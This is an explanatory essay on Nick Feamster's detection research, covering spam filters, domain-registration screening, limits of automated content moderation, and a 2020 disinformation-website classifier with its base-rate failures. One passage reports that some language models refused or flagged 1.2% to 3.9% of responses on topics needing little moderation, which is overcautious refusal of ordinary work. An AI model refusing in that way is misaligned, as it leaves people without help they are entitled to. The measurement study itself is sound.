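# Nick Feamster on AI-generated misinformation and the limits of detection

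## Who Nick Feamster is and what spam filtering taught him about detection

Nick Feamster is a computer scientist at the University of Chicago who measures how the internet behaves and builds tools to detect abuse on it. He earned his doctorate at MIT in 2005 and was a professor at Georgia Tech and then at Princeton, where he directed the Center for Information Technology Policy, according to ONUG's biography, *Nick Feamster*. At Chicago he is Neubauer Professor of Computer Science, and his research covers internet performance, security, privacy and censorship. His University of Chicago staff profile, *Nick Feamster*, lists a presidential early-career award for his contributions to cybersecurity, "notably spam filtering". In an undated message, Feamster announced that he was becoming director of technology policy at the university's Data Science Institute, with a particular interest in AI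 policy. It is unclear whether he still holds that post, since the staff profile and his homepage give his title at the institute as director of research.

### Three questions that people run together

Misinformation is false or misleading content, regardless of intent. Disinformation is misinformation spread with intent to deceive. Synthetic media is text, images, audio or video that AI made or substantially altered, and a deepfake is synthetic media that imitates a real person. People who call for software that "detects AI misinformation" tend to mix up whether content is false, whether AI generated it, and whether its source is abusive.

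Answering one of these questions doesn't settle the others. Someone can type a false rumour about a polling station by hand. A newspaper can publish an accurate, machine-written summary of last night's football results. A scammer can copy a genuine news article, word for word, onto a website that exists to steal passwords. Each question also requires different evidence. Checking whether a claim is true takes knowledge of the world, and finding out whether an AI wrote it means looking for traces of how the text was produced. Judging a source, which was the subject of Feamster's spam research, requires a record of what the source has done.

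### How to score a filter

Fingerprint matching detects an item by looking it up in a database of known items, so it cannot judge anything new. A classifier can, because it is a program that learns from labelled examples to sort new items into categories. It will also make mistakes, and four numbers describe them.

A hypothetical spam filter sorts 1,000 emails, of which 100 are spam. The base rate, the share of all the emails that are spam, is 10%. The filter flags 79 emails, of which 70 are spam and 9 are legitimate. Its recall, the share of the spam that it catches, is 70%. Its false positive rate, the share of the 900 legitimate emails that it wrongly flags, is 1%. Its precision, the share of flagged emails that are spam, is 70 out of 79, or 89%.

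Now give the same filter 1,000 emails of which only 10 are spam. It catches 7 of them and wrongly flags about 10 of the 990 legitimate ones, so precision drops to roughly 41% although the filter has not changed at all. In general, with recall *r*, false positive rate *f* and base rate *b*:

precision = *rb* / (*rb* + *f*(1 − *b*))

A false positive rate that sounds tiny can therefore be excellent or useless, depending on how rare the target is.

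### Judging the sender instead of the message

Many spam filters of the mid-2000s checked the content of messages, and spammers responded by rewriting them. Administrators had to keep updating their rules, while spammers could change a few words with almost no effort. In *Understanding the Network-Level Behavior of Spammers* (2006), Ramachandran and Feamster proposed looking instead at things a spammer would find hard to change, such as the network the mail came from.

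To study these, the two researchers, then at Georgia Tech, registered an internet domain with no legitimate email addresses, so every message it received was spam and nobody had to read the messages to label them. They collected more than 10 million over 17 months. For comparison, they used a large email provider's logs of about 700,000 legitimate messages.

Individual IP addresses, the numbers that identify machines on the internet, were a poor guide to spam. About 85% of the addresses that sent spam to the domain sent fewer than ten messages each. About 80% of the spam came from an address on at least one of eight blacklists of known spamming addresses, but even the most aggressive single list covered only about half. One small group of spammers hijacked large blocks of addresses. They announced a route to a block, sent their mail and then withdrew the route. Half of the addresses they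 used appeared on no blacklist.

The networks behind the addresses were steadier. Twenty of these networks (called "autonomous systems", each typically belonging to one internet provider or large organisation) accounted for 36% of the spam, and with a few exceptions they were not the ones that sent most of the legitimate mail. Broad ranges of IP addresses were less useful for filtering. Spam and legitimate mail were distributed across them in nearly the same way, so a filter that distrusted whole ranges would have penalised many innocent senders. Ramachandran and Feamster cautioned that data from a single domain could not support general conclusions about spam across the internet.

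That was a measurement study. Turning it into a working filter took a few more years and an intermediate attempt that relied on one behavioural feature, the number of messages an address sends to each recipient domain. The successor was SNARE, which Hao, Syed and colleagues presented in *Detecting Spammers with SNARE* (2009), with Feamster among the co-authors. It used thirteen features, none of which required reading the text of an email. They included:

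- the sender's network, and how tightly other email senders crowd around its IP address
- the distance between sender and recipient (90% of clearly legitimate messages travelled about 2,500 miles or less, against 28% of clear spam)
- the local time of day, since legitimate mail follows the working day and spam follows the hours when people leave their infected computers switched on
- whether the sending machine accepts connections on the ports that mail servers normally use (90% of spamming addresses had none of the four open)
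- the size of the message and the number of recipients, with averages over the previous 24 hours.

The data came from McAfee, a security company whose reputation service logged about 25 million messages a day on the one server the researchers used. They combined the features with a method called RuleFit, which grows decision trees, takes simple rules from them, and adds up the results as a weighted sum, F(*x*) = *a*₀ + Σ*aₘfₘ*(*x*), where each *fₘ* is a rule or a raw feature and each *aₘ* is its weight. One rule might combine a distant sender with closed mail ports. A positive total means the message is probably spam. The fitting procedure penalises large weights, which keeps the model from relying on rules that contribute little. The researchers trained the classifier on three days of mail, tested it on the next day, moved the window forward and repeated this ten times.

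They fixed recall at 70%, in line with the blacklists of the time, and asked how many legitimate messages SNARE would wrongly flag.

| What SNARE had to go on | False positive rate at 70% recall |
|---|---|
| The sender's network only | 0.76% |
| A single packet, before any message arrives | 0.44% |
| One whole message | 0.29% |
| The above plus 24 hours of history | 0.20% |
| The same, with a whitelist of 50 networks | 0.14% |
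| All features, but only senders absent from the training data | 5.2% |

The single-packet result is impressive because a mail server could turn a spammer away before accepting any of the message. The last row is less encouraging, since SNARE would have flagged about one in nineteen legitimate messages from senders with no track record. The whitelist figure is probably a little too favorable, because the networks responsible for most of the errors changed from day to day. The test also covered only mail that McAfee's own system had scored as certainly spam or certainly legitimate, which leaves out the doubtful cases where a filter is most likely to go wrong.

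The high base rate of spam helped SNARE a great deal. About 95% of the mail in the test was spam, so out of 10,000 emails SNARE would flag about 6,650 spam messages and one legitimate one. Hao and colleagues still thought the false positive rate was too high for SNARE to replace other filters. They proposed using it as a first pass that would send suspicious mail to a slower queue for closer inspection. The results would then be fed back into the classifier.

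### Flagging a domain before anyone uses it

A spam message usually contains a link, and the link needs a domain name. Blacklists generally catch a bad domain after an attack has begun. Shuang Hao, Feamster's doctoral student, worked on catching such domains at the moment of purchase. *Early Detection of Spam-Related Activity* (Hao, 2014) described an early version of the system, PREDATOR. Hao, Feamster, Alex Kantchelian, Brad Miller and Vern Paxson published the paper on it two years later.

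An example from Hao's thesis shows why this might be possible. In one five-minute period in March 2012, customers of Moniker, a registrar (a company that sells domain names), registered 126 .com domains. Blacklists or a spam trap later picked up 125 of them. Many of the names were near-copies, such as "askhomelender" and "askhomelenders", yet the blacklists found them at very different times, some within a week and one after 122 days. Anyone who had looked at the whole batch on the day it was registered would have had good reason to be suspicious.

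PREDATOR turns that suspicion into 22 features. Some describe the purchase: the registrar, the servers that will direct traffic to the domain, the hour and weekday, the number of years paid for, and the spelling of the name, including its similarity to known spam domains. Others describe the name's history, such as whether it is new or was registered again after a previous owner let it lapse. The rest describe the batch, meaning all the domains that the same registrar sold in the same five minutes. Hao built a statistical model of each registrar's normal sales and computed how improbable a batch of that size would be. Using a strict threshold, Hao found that 42% of spammers' .com domains came from abnormal spikes, compared with 15% of all new .com domains.

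The classifier was a Convex Polytope Machine, which separates two classes with several flat boundaries instead of one. Hao wanted a method that was quick enough to retrain regularly on a very large number of registrations and could handle a rare target. For the published version, the researchers tested PREDATOR on five months of .com and .net registrations, which covered 12.8 million domains according to TheDomains' *2 Universities Develop PREDATOR To Find Malicious Domains As Early As Registration* (2016). *PREDATOR* (2016) reports 70% recall with a false positive rate of 0.35%, and says the system typically detected domains days or weeks before the blacklists did.

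Those rates are similar to SNARE's, but the base rate is different. In Hao's data, fewer than 3% of new domains had a link to spam. With 80,000 registrations a day, roughly the volume PREDATOR had to handle, a 3% base rate would mean 2,400 spam domains, of which the system would catch 1,680 while wrongly flagging about 270 legitimate ones. So around one flagged domain in seven would belong to a legitimate customer, and the share would rise if spam domains were rarer. Some of these apparent errors may be real spam domains that the blacklists missed, since Hao had to use blacklists to label the domains and considered them imperfect. Even so, a registrar should not treat a flag from PREDATOR as conclusive.

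In Princeton University's *New tool detects malicious websites before they cause harm* (2016), Feamster said that a registrar warned by PREDATOR could "at least wait and do more due diligence" before selling the name. As in SNARE, a quick automatic score determines which cases get more time-consuming scrutiny.

### Why spam suited this approach

Feamster told Princeton University that PREDATOR grew out of an old intuition that abusers and ordinary customers behave differently online, and that the difference ought to be measurable. Spam was a good place to test it, partly because researchers could get the data. They could attract spam with an empty domain, obtain logs from a security company and follow changes to the .com registry every five minutes. The results were also useful to people who ran mail systems. Yahoo and McAfee built some of the group's network-level features into their spam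 filters, according to Hao.

Spammers also left traces that were hard to remove. Hao and colleagues acknowledged that a spammer could evade every one of SNARE's features to some degree. Randomising message lengths is easy, for example. But a spammer who sends only to nearby recipients, keeps office hours and uses fewer machines in each network loses much of the benefit of controlling hijacked computers. Similarly, a spammer who stops buying domains in bulk has fewer replacements when the old ones are blacklisted. These detection methods rely on the spammer's need for volume, so they should be weaker against someone who needs only one convincing website or a handful of accounts. That inference goes beyond the spam research, though Feamster and his co-authors later tried similar methods on disinformation websites in Hounsel, Holland and colleagues (2020), *Identifying Disinformation Websites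 Using Infrastructure Features*.

The defence already had a gap in 2009. Large mail providers told the SNARE researchers that spammers were starting to send from ordinary webmail accounts, so one IP address carried both spam and a great deal of legitimate mail. A filter that judges mail by its source can do little to separate the two. Hao and colleagues wrote that such an address is "neither good nor bad" and would need more sophisticated features.

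Finally, people broadly agreed on what counted as spam. The usual definition, unsolicited bulk email, depends on how someone sends a message, not on whether the message is true. People may disagree about a particular newsletter, but few would dispute that mail sent to a domain that has never had a user is spam. The researchers' labels were imperfect because blacklists were incomplete and McAfee's scores contained errors, but better data could in principle have fixed that. By 2018 Feamster was arguing that success against spam had misled people debating how to moderate speech.

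## The 2018 argument that moderating speech is harder than filtering spam

On 20 March 2018, the Alexander von Humboldt Institute for Internet and Society (HIIG) in Berlin hosted a workshop on using AI to govern online communication. Feamster, then at Princeton, gave one of the two opening statements, according to HIIG's *The turn to artificial intelligence in governing communication online*. The next day, Princeton's Freedom to Tinker blog published his essay *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Online Content Moderation*. He argued that success against spam had misled people about content moderation, the work of deciding which user posts to publish, flag or remove.

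Only part of the essay is his own argument. He described what he told the workshop, then listed what he learned from others there, and finished with takeaways that mix the two. The organisers, Gollatz, Beer and Katzenbach, recorded many of the same points in *The Turn to Artificial Intelligence in Governing Communication Online* (2018) as the views of participants in general. Their report is weak independent confirmation because it came out six months later and some of its sentences are almost identical to his.

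### The legal pressure on platforms

A safe harbour is a legal rule that protects a platform from liability for what its users post. In the United States, Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act gives platforms broad immunity. The Digital Millennium Copyright Act (DMCA) protects them from copyright damages if they remove infringing material once they know about it. Articles 12 to 15 of the European Union's eCommerce Directive offered comparable protection.

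By early 2018 legislators wanted to narrow these rules. Bills in both houses of Congress would have withdrawn the safe harbour from platforms that failed to remove illegal content related to sex trafficking. The EU was considering limits on safe harbour for content involving child sex abuse, incitement to terrorism, some hate speech and copyright infringement. Germany had gone further with a law allowing fines of up to €50 million for social networks that did not remove identified illegal hate speech within 24 hours. Gollatz and colleagues warned that platforms might respond by rushing out opaque and imprecise filters.

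The European Commission wrote in 2017 that fully automated deletion could be "particularly effective" where there was little doubt that material was illegal. Stanford CIS (2017), an internet policy centre at Stanford's law school, quoted that passage and named Feamster and his co-author Evan Engstrom as technical experts who did not share the Commission's confidence in algorithms.

### Why copyright matching fails

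Feamster told the workshop about his group's research on spam and scam hosting. He said other people had assumed from such work that if software could catch spam, platforms could start filtering copyright violations and hate speech as easily as "flipping a switch". His own spam filters classified senders, so their accuracy doesn't show how well software can assess what somebody has written.

His main evidence came from copyright, which ought to be an easy case because the owner of a song can supply a reference copy and the software only has to recognise it. In *The Limits of Filtering* (2017), Feamster and Engstrom, who worked for the startup advocacy group Engine, examined the common methods and found problems with all of them.

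The crudest method searches for metadata such as a file's title. Warner Bros. ran an automated search for copies of its film *The Box* and wrongly demanded the removal of links to "The Box That Changed Britain". A more precise method computes a hash, a short code derived from every bit of a file. Two different files almost never share a hash, so wrong matches are rare, but the hash changes completely if someone trims a song by a fraction of a second or converts it to another audio format.

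Acoustic fingerprints are harder to evade because they describe the sound. Engstrom and Feamster examined Echoprint, an open-source tool whose users included Spotify. Echoprint divides a recording into eight frequency bands and detects when notes or beats begin in each. It turns the gaps between these onsets into codes, then looks up which known tracks contain the same codes. A 30-second clip produces about 800 codes. The tool reports a match only if one track scores well above all the others. Changing the file format leaves the timing of the music intact, so Echoprint can still match the recording, but a live performance or a change in playback speed can prevent a match.

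Echoprint's designers tested it with a database of 30 million audio files and reported an error rate of 1–2%. Engstrom and Feamster compared this with the 0.1% false positive rate that mail providers will tolerate in a spam filter, and concluded that Echoprint would frequently obstruct legitimate speech. The comparison is imperfect because the 1–2% includes cases where Echoprint failed to recognise a track in the database, whereas the 0.1% counts only legitimate messages wrongly flagged. These figures therefore don't show how often Echoprint would flag an innocent upload.

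Their other objection is more serious, because better matching would not resolve it. Software can detect a certain song in a video, but it can't determine whether the uploader had permission or whether the use was fair use, the American doctrine that allows some unlicensed copying for purposes such as teaching and criticism. The reference database may also be wrong. Engstrom and Feamster cited a study in which nearly 5% of takedown notices, equivalent to about 4.5 million requests, did not match the allegedly infringed work.

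The report also covers the cost of filtering. YouTube spent $60 million on its matching system, Content ID. SoundCloud spent more than €5 million on its own system and needed seven full-time employees to maintain it. Medium-sized file hosts reported paying between $10,000 and $50,000 a month in licence fees alone. Many sites would also have little infringing material to catch. The crowdfunding site Kickstarter had hosted about 338,000 projects by 2017, and it removed only 78 for copyright reasons in all of 2015. A filter that wrongly flagged 1% of projects would have flagged about 3,400 legitimate ones over the site's history. Engine had an interest in sparing startups this expense, and the report openly argues against mandatory filtering, but the base rate problem is still real.

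### From matching to meaning

All of these copyright tools match files against known works. (Watermark detectors for AI output also rely on matching, since they search for a known signal.) Feamster contrasted matching with classifying the meaning of "content that has never been seen before", and wrote that people who treated detection as a solved problem were overlooking the difference. He added that the designers of fingerprinting technology had sometimes encouraged the mistake.

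If a platform has a terrorist group's recruitment video in its database, it can find other copies by matching. With a new video, a classifier has to work out whether the video recruits for the group, reports on it or makes fun of it. Feamster argued that classifiers can detect only proxies for meaning, such as an ISIS flag or a large area of bare skin. The flag would appear in both the recruitment video and a news report about it. For this reason, he considered hate speech and incitement harder to moderate than copyright infringement. He thought parody and irony were among the cases most likely to be misclassified.

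Other people at the workshop raised two more difficulties. One was that countries define illegal speech differently. Nazi propaganda is illegal in Germany, and insulting the king is illegal in Spain. The correct label for a post therefore depends on where the reader is, a problem spam researchers had mostly not faced. Feamster concluded that each jurisdiction would need its own classifier.

The other difficulty was that language changes. Several participants said that most automated filters of the time simply flagged keywords. Such filters go out of date as words acquire new meanings, and they produce false positives when the targets of a slur start using it themselves.

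Feamster did not discuss misinformation in the essay, but research he later co-authored supports extending his argument to it. Schaffner, Bhagoji and colleagues (2024), in *Community Guidelines Make this the Best Party on the Internet*, collected the moderation policies of 43 large platforms and labelled what each passage did. Of the passages that described what a platform would moderate as misleading content, only 2.3% were definitions and the rest were examples. The true share of definitions may be somewhat higher, because the researchers generally counted a passage as a definition only if it used explicit wording such as "we define". Facebook acknowledged in its policy that it could not list everything it prohibited as misinformation, since what is true can change from one minute to the next. The labels for a misinformation classifier are therefore unstable even within one country and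 one company.

### Who controls the decisions

Half of the essay is about power. Feamster heard at the workshop that people use complaints to silence others, which participants called "snitching". Large campaigns of takedown requests can target oppressed groups, such as Rohingya Muslims, and platforms tend to remove the content first and restore it slowly, if at all. He suspected that some campaigns were automated but said this was only his intuition. He also cited a report that Facebook had gone from removing 50% of the content Israel asked it to remove to 95% within a year. Israel may have become better at identifying posts that broke the rules, so the rise does not prove censorship, but nobody outside Facebook could check whether that was the reason.

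Fingerprint matching had a similar problem. In 2017 Twitter, Facebook, YouTube and Microsoft formed the Global Internet Forum to Counter Terrorism, which shared a database of hashes of terrorist content. Feamster found almost nothing about it online apart from a few company blog posts. He wrote that a lawful video added to the database by mistake would be next to impossible to remove, and that smaller companies outside the forum could not use the database at all. An error in a shared database also spreads to every member that acts on it.

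Feamster was most struck by the contrast with his earlier research, for which data had been relatively easy to get. Social media platforms held the data, wrote the rules, and chose the algorithms and the features those algorithms used, and they kept all of it "under lock and key". He asked how a user would even learn that a post had been taken down, who trained the classifiers, and why the public should trust companies that sometimes profit from suppressing speech.

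The companies did publish some numbers, but these were not very informative. In 2018 Mark Zuckerberg told the US Senate that, of the ISIS and Al Qaeda content Facebook removed, AI had flagged 99% before any human saw it, as the digital rights group EFF recalled in 2026. Recall and precision can't be calculated from this figure, because it leaves out the content Facebook missed and how many removals were mistaken.

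Workshop participants widely agreed that people would always have to be involved in moderation to deal with mistakes, and that AI should assist them by sorting cases. Feamster agreed, and called the division of labour between people and AI an unsolved technical, social and legal problem. In a later television interview, quoted in UChicago CS's *Prof. Nick Feamster Discusses Facebook Content Moderation on Chicago Tonight*, he said that platforms process hundreds of millions of posts a day. A law that requires platforms to moderate every post in effect requires automation, because no workforce could review them all.

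Those two positions are compatible only if the software is accurate. If users make 200 million posts a day, nearly all of them harmless, a false positive rate of 0.1% produces about 200,000 wrongly flagged posts, or ten for each of the 20,000 moderators that Facebook planned to have in 2018. At 2%, each moderator would have 200 a day to review, on top of the posts that do break the rules. Reviewers also see the posts that the classifier misses only if a user reports them.

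Feamster wanted outsiders to measure what platforms remove, starting with a limited forum or topic. His model was Politwoops, which tracked politicians' deleted tweets. Such a tool can show that a post has vanished, though it may be hard to tell whether the platform or the author removed it. He had spent years measuring censorship of internet protocols, and he compared that work to looking for a lost key under the lamppost, because the real power over speech had moved to the platforms. He called for new technical, legal, economic and social mechanisms to hold the platforms accountable, but did not say what most of these would be.

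Schaffner and colleagues were more concrete six years later. They proposed that platforms publish their policies in standard places, possibly in a machine-readable format, and that researchers audit whether platforms do what they promise. They acknowledged the main objection, that explaining exactly how a platform detects violations may help people evade detection.

### How well language models moderate

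The filters that participants described in 2018 looked for keywords. A platform can now give a language model its written policy and ask whether a post breaks it. Dave Willner, a former head of trust and safety at OpenAI, thinks this could improve on people. He called them "bad at content moderation" in a talk reported in *Dave Willner on Moderating with AI* (Iyer, 2024).

There is good evidence that models can identify clear violations. *Can Foundation Models Moderate Online Content?* (2026) tested how well models that process both text and images apply the policy of the social network Bluesky. The models scored well on posts that moderators had acted on, even with brief instructions. Across the tests, more detailed instructions brought their decisions closer to those of human annotators.

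Ordinary posts are harder to classify than moderated ones. *Benchmarking System One Models in Online Moderation* (2026) reports that Gemma 4, an open model from Google, had an F1 score of 92 on moderated posts but 52 on a random sample when given the full policy. F1 combines precision and recall, and reaches 100 only when both are perfect. An F1 of 52 could mean, for example, that the model catches 90% of violations but only 37% of the posts it flags are violations. Violations are rarer in a random sample, which probably explains part of the drop. The model made no mistakes on a set of posts with no violations, so borderline posts may be responsible for much of the rest.

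*Policy Over Purpose* (Chance and Chang, 2026) is a more direct test of what Feamster heard in Berlin. It uses 300 social media posts, each containing one of three slurs. At least five members of the relevant community had judged whether each post used the slur in a derogatory way or a reclaimed one, such as to express pride or camaraderie. The researchers compared these judgements with the output of four general-purpose language models and four built for moderation.

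Agreement was poor. The systems scored between −0.10 and 0.30 on Cohen's kappa, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. They did worst on the slur that Black communities have reclaimed. About 59% of the posts were reclaimed uses, so a program that always answered "reclaimed" would have been right that often. Only two systems did better, both after receiving extra definitions. The definitions made two other systems worse. They greatly improved the F1 score of a fifth, Google's ShieldGemma, but mainly by making it more lenient towards every post, including the derogatory ones.

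These results probably understate what the best current models can do. The general-purpose models included GPT-4o and small versions of Llama 3 and Gemma 2, all now old. One of the moderation systems, WildGuard, flagged every reclaimed post, but its developers had built it mainly to screen conversations with chatbots. The human judges were also told to assume that the author belonged to the group in question, which a platform often has no way of knowing. Even a much better model would face this last problem, because the same sentence can be friendly from one person and abusive from another, and a model can't distinguish the two if the post doesn't reveal who is speaking.

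Language models have weakened the technical half of Feamster's argument. Moderation no longer has to depend on keywords, and software can use far more context than a flag or a patch of skin. The claim that every jurisdiction needs its own classifier also looks dated, because one model could apply German rules to one post and Spanish rules to another. But someone still has to write those rules, and a model that follows a policy perfectly will reproduce whatever is vague or unfair in it.

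If anything, the argument about secrecy has become stronger, because a platform that buys its moderation from an AI company adds another set of decisions that outsiders cannot inspect. *Longitudinal Monitoring of LLM Content Moderation of Social Issues* (2025) repeatedly tested AI companies' systems on topics that should need little or no moderation. OpenAI's moderation tool flagged 2.4% of responses, while GPT-4.1 refused 3.9% and GPT-5 refused 1.2%. The treatment of topics also changed over time without public explanation. Chance and Chang found that systems marketed for the same job differed so much that how a reclaimed slur was treated depended largely on which vendor a platform had chosen.

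People whose posts disappear also have few ways to object. In the policies Schaffner and colleagues studied, appeals took up 8.1% of the text on copyright, where the law sets out a procedure, and 1.5% of the text on misleading content. EFF concluded in 2026 that AI moderation had become permanent on platforms, but that many of the safeguards campaigners and researchers had asked for were not yet fully in place.

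The EU's Digital Services Act has since mandated some of the outside scrutiny that Feamster wanted, by requiring platforms to give researchers access to data. But Burnat and Davidson (2025), in *The Accountability Paradox*, found that X, Reddit, TikTok and Meta had restricted the software interfaces through which researchers collect that data, leaving "audit blind-spots" in moderation and the algorithms that promote content. Websites are easier for outsiders to study, and in 2020 Feamster and his colleagues tried to detect disinformation on them.

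## The 2020 experiment in detecting disinformation websites

SNARE classified email senders by how their mail travelled, and PREDATOR did the same for domains using how their owners bought them. In 2020 Feamster and five Princeton researchers (Austin Hounsel, Jordan Holland, Ben Kaiser, Kevin Borgolte and Jonathan Mayer) tested whether the same approach could find websites that pose as news outlets. They hypothesized that a disinformation site may look like a real newspaper to readers but differ from one in its domain registration, security certificate and hosting. These features exist before a site publishes anything, so a platform might detect the site before its first story spreads.

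Hounsel and colleagues presented the results at a USENIX workshop in August 2020. A longer draft of the paper, *Supporting Early and Scalable Discovery of Disinformation Websites* (2020), describes the experiment in more detail.

### Which sites counted as disinformation

The researchers defined a disinformation website as one that appears to carry news about politics and current events but departs significantly from the standards of professional journalism. A partisan outlet still counted as news if it named its authors, had a corrections policy and avoided extreme sensationalism. The definition doesn't consider intent or require proof that a particular story is false.

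It also covers satirical sites that readers can't easily recognize as satire, partly because operators of disinformation sites had begun to protect themselves by claiming in small print that their sites were satirical. Hounsel and colleagues wanted platforms to know about such sites but took no position on what platforms should do about them.

To collect examples, the team merged lists from fact-checkers, news organisations and academics. They removed obvious satire and "hyperpartisan" news, including InfoWars, which left 769 sites. (*On the Infrastructure Providers That Support Misinformation Websites* (Han, Kumar and Durumeric, 2022) counted InfoWars as misinformation.) Of the 769 sites, 582 had already gone offline, been put up for sale or turned into something else, such as a source of malware. The researchers reconstructed the features of 364 of these from archived records, which gave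 them 551 disinformation sites in total, about a third of them still active.

For comparison, the researchers gathered 553 authentic news sites and 555 other sites that people had linked to on Twitter. About half of the news sites came from Amazon's web traffic service and half from a directory of local media. The "other" group is vastly larger on the real web, but the researchers kept the three groups about equal because a classifier trained on realistic proportions could make very few errors just by calling everything "other".

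### How the classifier worked

The classifier used 33 features, which came from three sources:

- **The domain:** whether its name contains a word such as "herald", "tribune" or "chronicle", how long the name is, how old the domain is, which registrar sold it, and whether the owner paid to hide their identity in the public registration record.
- **The certificate**, which lets a browser encrypt its connection to a site: who issued it, for example, and whether it has expired.
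- **The hosting:** the network where the site sits and some of the software it runs on, such as its WordPress theme.

The news-like words were the most useful feature. They help to separate news sites, real or fake, from other sites such as a shoe shop's, but can't identify the fake ones by themselves. Overall, domain features were the most useful, hosting features helped moderately and certificate features contributed little. This was convenient because a site's domain exists before the rest of the site. The researchers gave the example of a new domain that sounds like a local newspaper but has its infrastructure overseas. A person could then investigate and find that no such newspaper exists.

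The model was a random forest, a large collection of decision trees. Each tree applies a series of tests to a site, such as whether the domain is less than a year old or the name contains "news", and then estimates which group the site belongs to. A single tree tends to fit accidents of its training data. A random forest therefore trains each tree on a different random sample of the examples and considers only a random subset of features at each step, so that the trees make different mistakes. The forest averages their estimates and picks the group with the highest average.

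On the curated sites, the classifier achieved a ROC AUC of 0.95 for disinformation. The ROC (receiver operating characteristic) curve plots recall against the false positive rate as the threshold for flagging a site becomes looser, and AUC is the area under that curve. An AUC of 0.95 means that, for a random disinformation site and a random site from the other two groups, the classifier gives the disinformation site the higher disinformation score 95% of the time. Random guessing would give an AUC of 0.5.

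AUC doesn't depend on the base rate. This makes it useful for comparing classifiers, but it also means a platform can't use AUC alone to work out how many of the flagged sites would really be disinformation.

### Five days on the live web

In a pilot in February 2019, the researchers connected the classifier to four live feeds: newly registered domains with news-like names, newly issued certificates, links posted on Twitter, and links posted on Reddit. Over five days, the classifier processed 1,326,151 sites and labeled 136,550 of them, or about 10%, as disinformation.

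The team then checked by hand a random sample of 100 sites from Twitter that the classifier had flagged as disinformation. Five were disinformation, a precision of 0.05 (the longer draft gave 0.09). With such a small sample, the true precision could plausibly have been from about 2% to 11%, but even 11% is far below what the curated test might lead one to expect. Two of the sites the researchers found had not appeared in any public report on disinformation.

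Hounsel and colleagues thought the drop occurred mainly because hardly any of the sites people share on Twitter are disinformation. They also suspected that their training data contributed. Investigators often discover disinformation sites in clusters, because one company or network runs several, so a list of known sites may not represent the unknown ones. The classifier may also have overfitted, learning quirks of those particular networks instead of anything general about disinformation.

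A hypothetical example shows how much precision a classifier can lose when disinformation sites are rare. Suppose a classifier with 90% recall and a 1.7% false positive rate checks 30,000 sites.

| | One site in 3 is disinformation | One site in 1,000 is disinformation |
|---|---|---|
| Disinformation sites | 10,000 | 30 |
| Correctly flagged | 9,000 | 27 |
| Harmless sites flagged | 340 | about 509 |
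| Precision | 96% | 5% |

The first column has roughly the proportions of the curated dataset, and the second is closer to what a social media platform would face.

The pilot's real false positive rate must have been much higher than 1.7%, because the classifier flagged about 10% of everything it classified. A rate that high is still compatible with an AUC of 0.95. If the scores of disinformation sites and other sites follow bell curves of equal width, a classifier with that AUC can detect about 85% of disinformation sites while flagging 10% of harmless ones. Its precision would then be 5% if about one site in 160 were disinformation. So the rarity of disinformation could explain the pilot's result by itself, although overfitting may well have contributed. The hand-checked samples were too small to show how much disinformation was in the feeds, so the effects of rarity and overfitting can't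 be separated.

The researchers still considered deployment plausible, because people could discard the false alarms quickly. This is reasonable for a single flagged site, since a reviewer can recognize a shoe shop's site at a glance. The volume is a bigger problem, because the pilot flagged about 27,000 sites a day. At one minute each, checking them all would take 57 people working eight-hour shifts. A platform could review only the most suspicious sites, but it would then miss more disinformation. The pilot instead put each site in its most probable group.

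The longer draft also warns that removing authentic news, satire or political commentary would threaten free speech, and it recommends against letting automated systems replace moderators. The team built a trial Chrome extension that warned users before they opened a flagged site and showed the three features that had counted most against the site. At 5% precision, nearly all of these warnings would be wrong unless someone had checked the sites first.

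The draft and the published paper differ in tone. The draft called the pilot a success and said its precision was enough to validate the design. The published version still described deployment as feasible but ended by urging researchers to move beyond methods that are "only strong on paper".

### What it costs to evade

Rewriting an article, by hand or with AI, does not change a site's infrastructure features. To evade the classifier, the owner has to change the infrastructure, and Hounsel and colleagues argued that this favours the defender.

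Anyone can easily switch to a different WordPress theme or renew an expired certificate. Other changes cost money, such as registering a domain for several years, moving to a more trustworthy host, or replacing a cheap novelty domain ending with a more expensive one. The age of a domain was among the most predictive features, and faking it requires planning well ahead or buying an established domain. The researchers suggested that a later version could look for changes of ownership. Some changes would undermine the purpose of the site. An owner could take "herald" or "news" out of the name, but readers might then be less likely to believe the site.

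Later research suggests that these burdens are real but modest. Han and colleagues studied the companies that kept 440 misinformation and hate sites online. When a major site lost its host or registrar, it nearly always came back with another. Many sites didn't need an obscure provider. Cloudflare, which speeds up websites and protects them from attack, served 34% of the misinformation sites but also 20% of mainstream ones. A classifier can get some information from that difference, but using Cloudflare would be a poor reason on its own to flag a site.

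These sites appeared more vulnerable to losing their income. About 63% of them carried advertising, compared with 35% of mainstream sites, and Han and colleagues found cases of sites that stopped producing misinformation after both advertising networks and payment processors had dropped them. They acknowledged that this evidence is anecdotal, but it suggests that a platform or advertiser that identifies such a site may achieve more by cutting off its income than by trying to get it taken offline.

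Changing the domain name is also easy, and it works well against blocklists. The founders of YourNewsWire, a site that fact-checkers had repeatedly criticised, blamed Facebook's fact-checking for lost revenue and in 2019 moved to a new address, NewsPunch. Carragher, Williams and Carley (2024) describe this case in *Detection and Discovery of Misinformation Sources using Attributed Webgraphs* and report that more than half of the domains on unmaintained blocklists from 2017 to 2019 were dead. A move like this should work less well against an infrastructure classifier, because a new domain's lack of history counts against it, but this also penalises honest news sites in their first year.

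### The 2025 review

In *SoK* (short for "systematization of knowledge", a type of review paper in computer security), Madelyne Xiao and Jonathan Mayer of Princeton examined whether such problems were common across the field. They surveyed 248 papers on detecting misinformation and studied the methods of 87 of them in depth. They presented the review at the USENIX Security conference in August 2025. Mayer was also one of Feamster's co-authors on the 2020 paper, so the review is not a fully independent check on it.

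About 70% of the papers that reported performance figures claimed an accuracy above 80% on at least one task. Fewer than 10% of the methods had been tested on data from the time of the study, and fewer than 5% in real time. Xiao and Mayer report that performance dropped steeply in the few real-time tests. One was the 2020 pilot. In another, a system by Chen and Freire for finding political disinformation sites on Twitter did much worse than it had on historical data, where its AUC was 0.97.

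The review also identified a flaw in the 2020 training data. All of the authentic news sites were active, but only 34% of the disinformation sites were. The classifier could therefore have learned to recognise features of dead websites. This would have helped it on the curated test but not on Twitter, where people mostly share links that work.

Xiao and Mayer then reran three published methods, choosing highly cited ones whose code and data they could obtain. Fewer than 30% of their attempts to get both succeeded, which seriously limited their choice.

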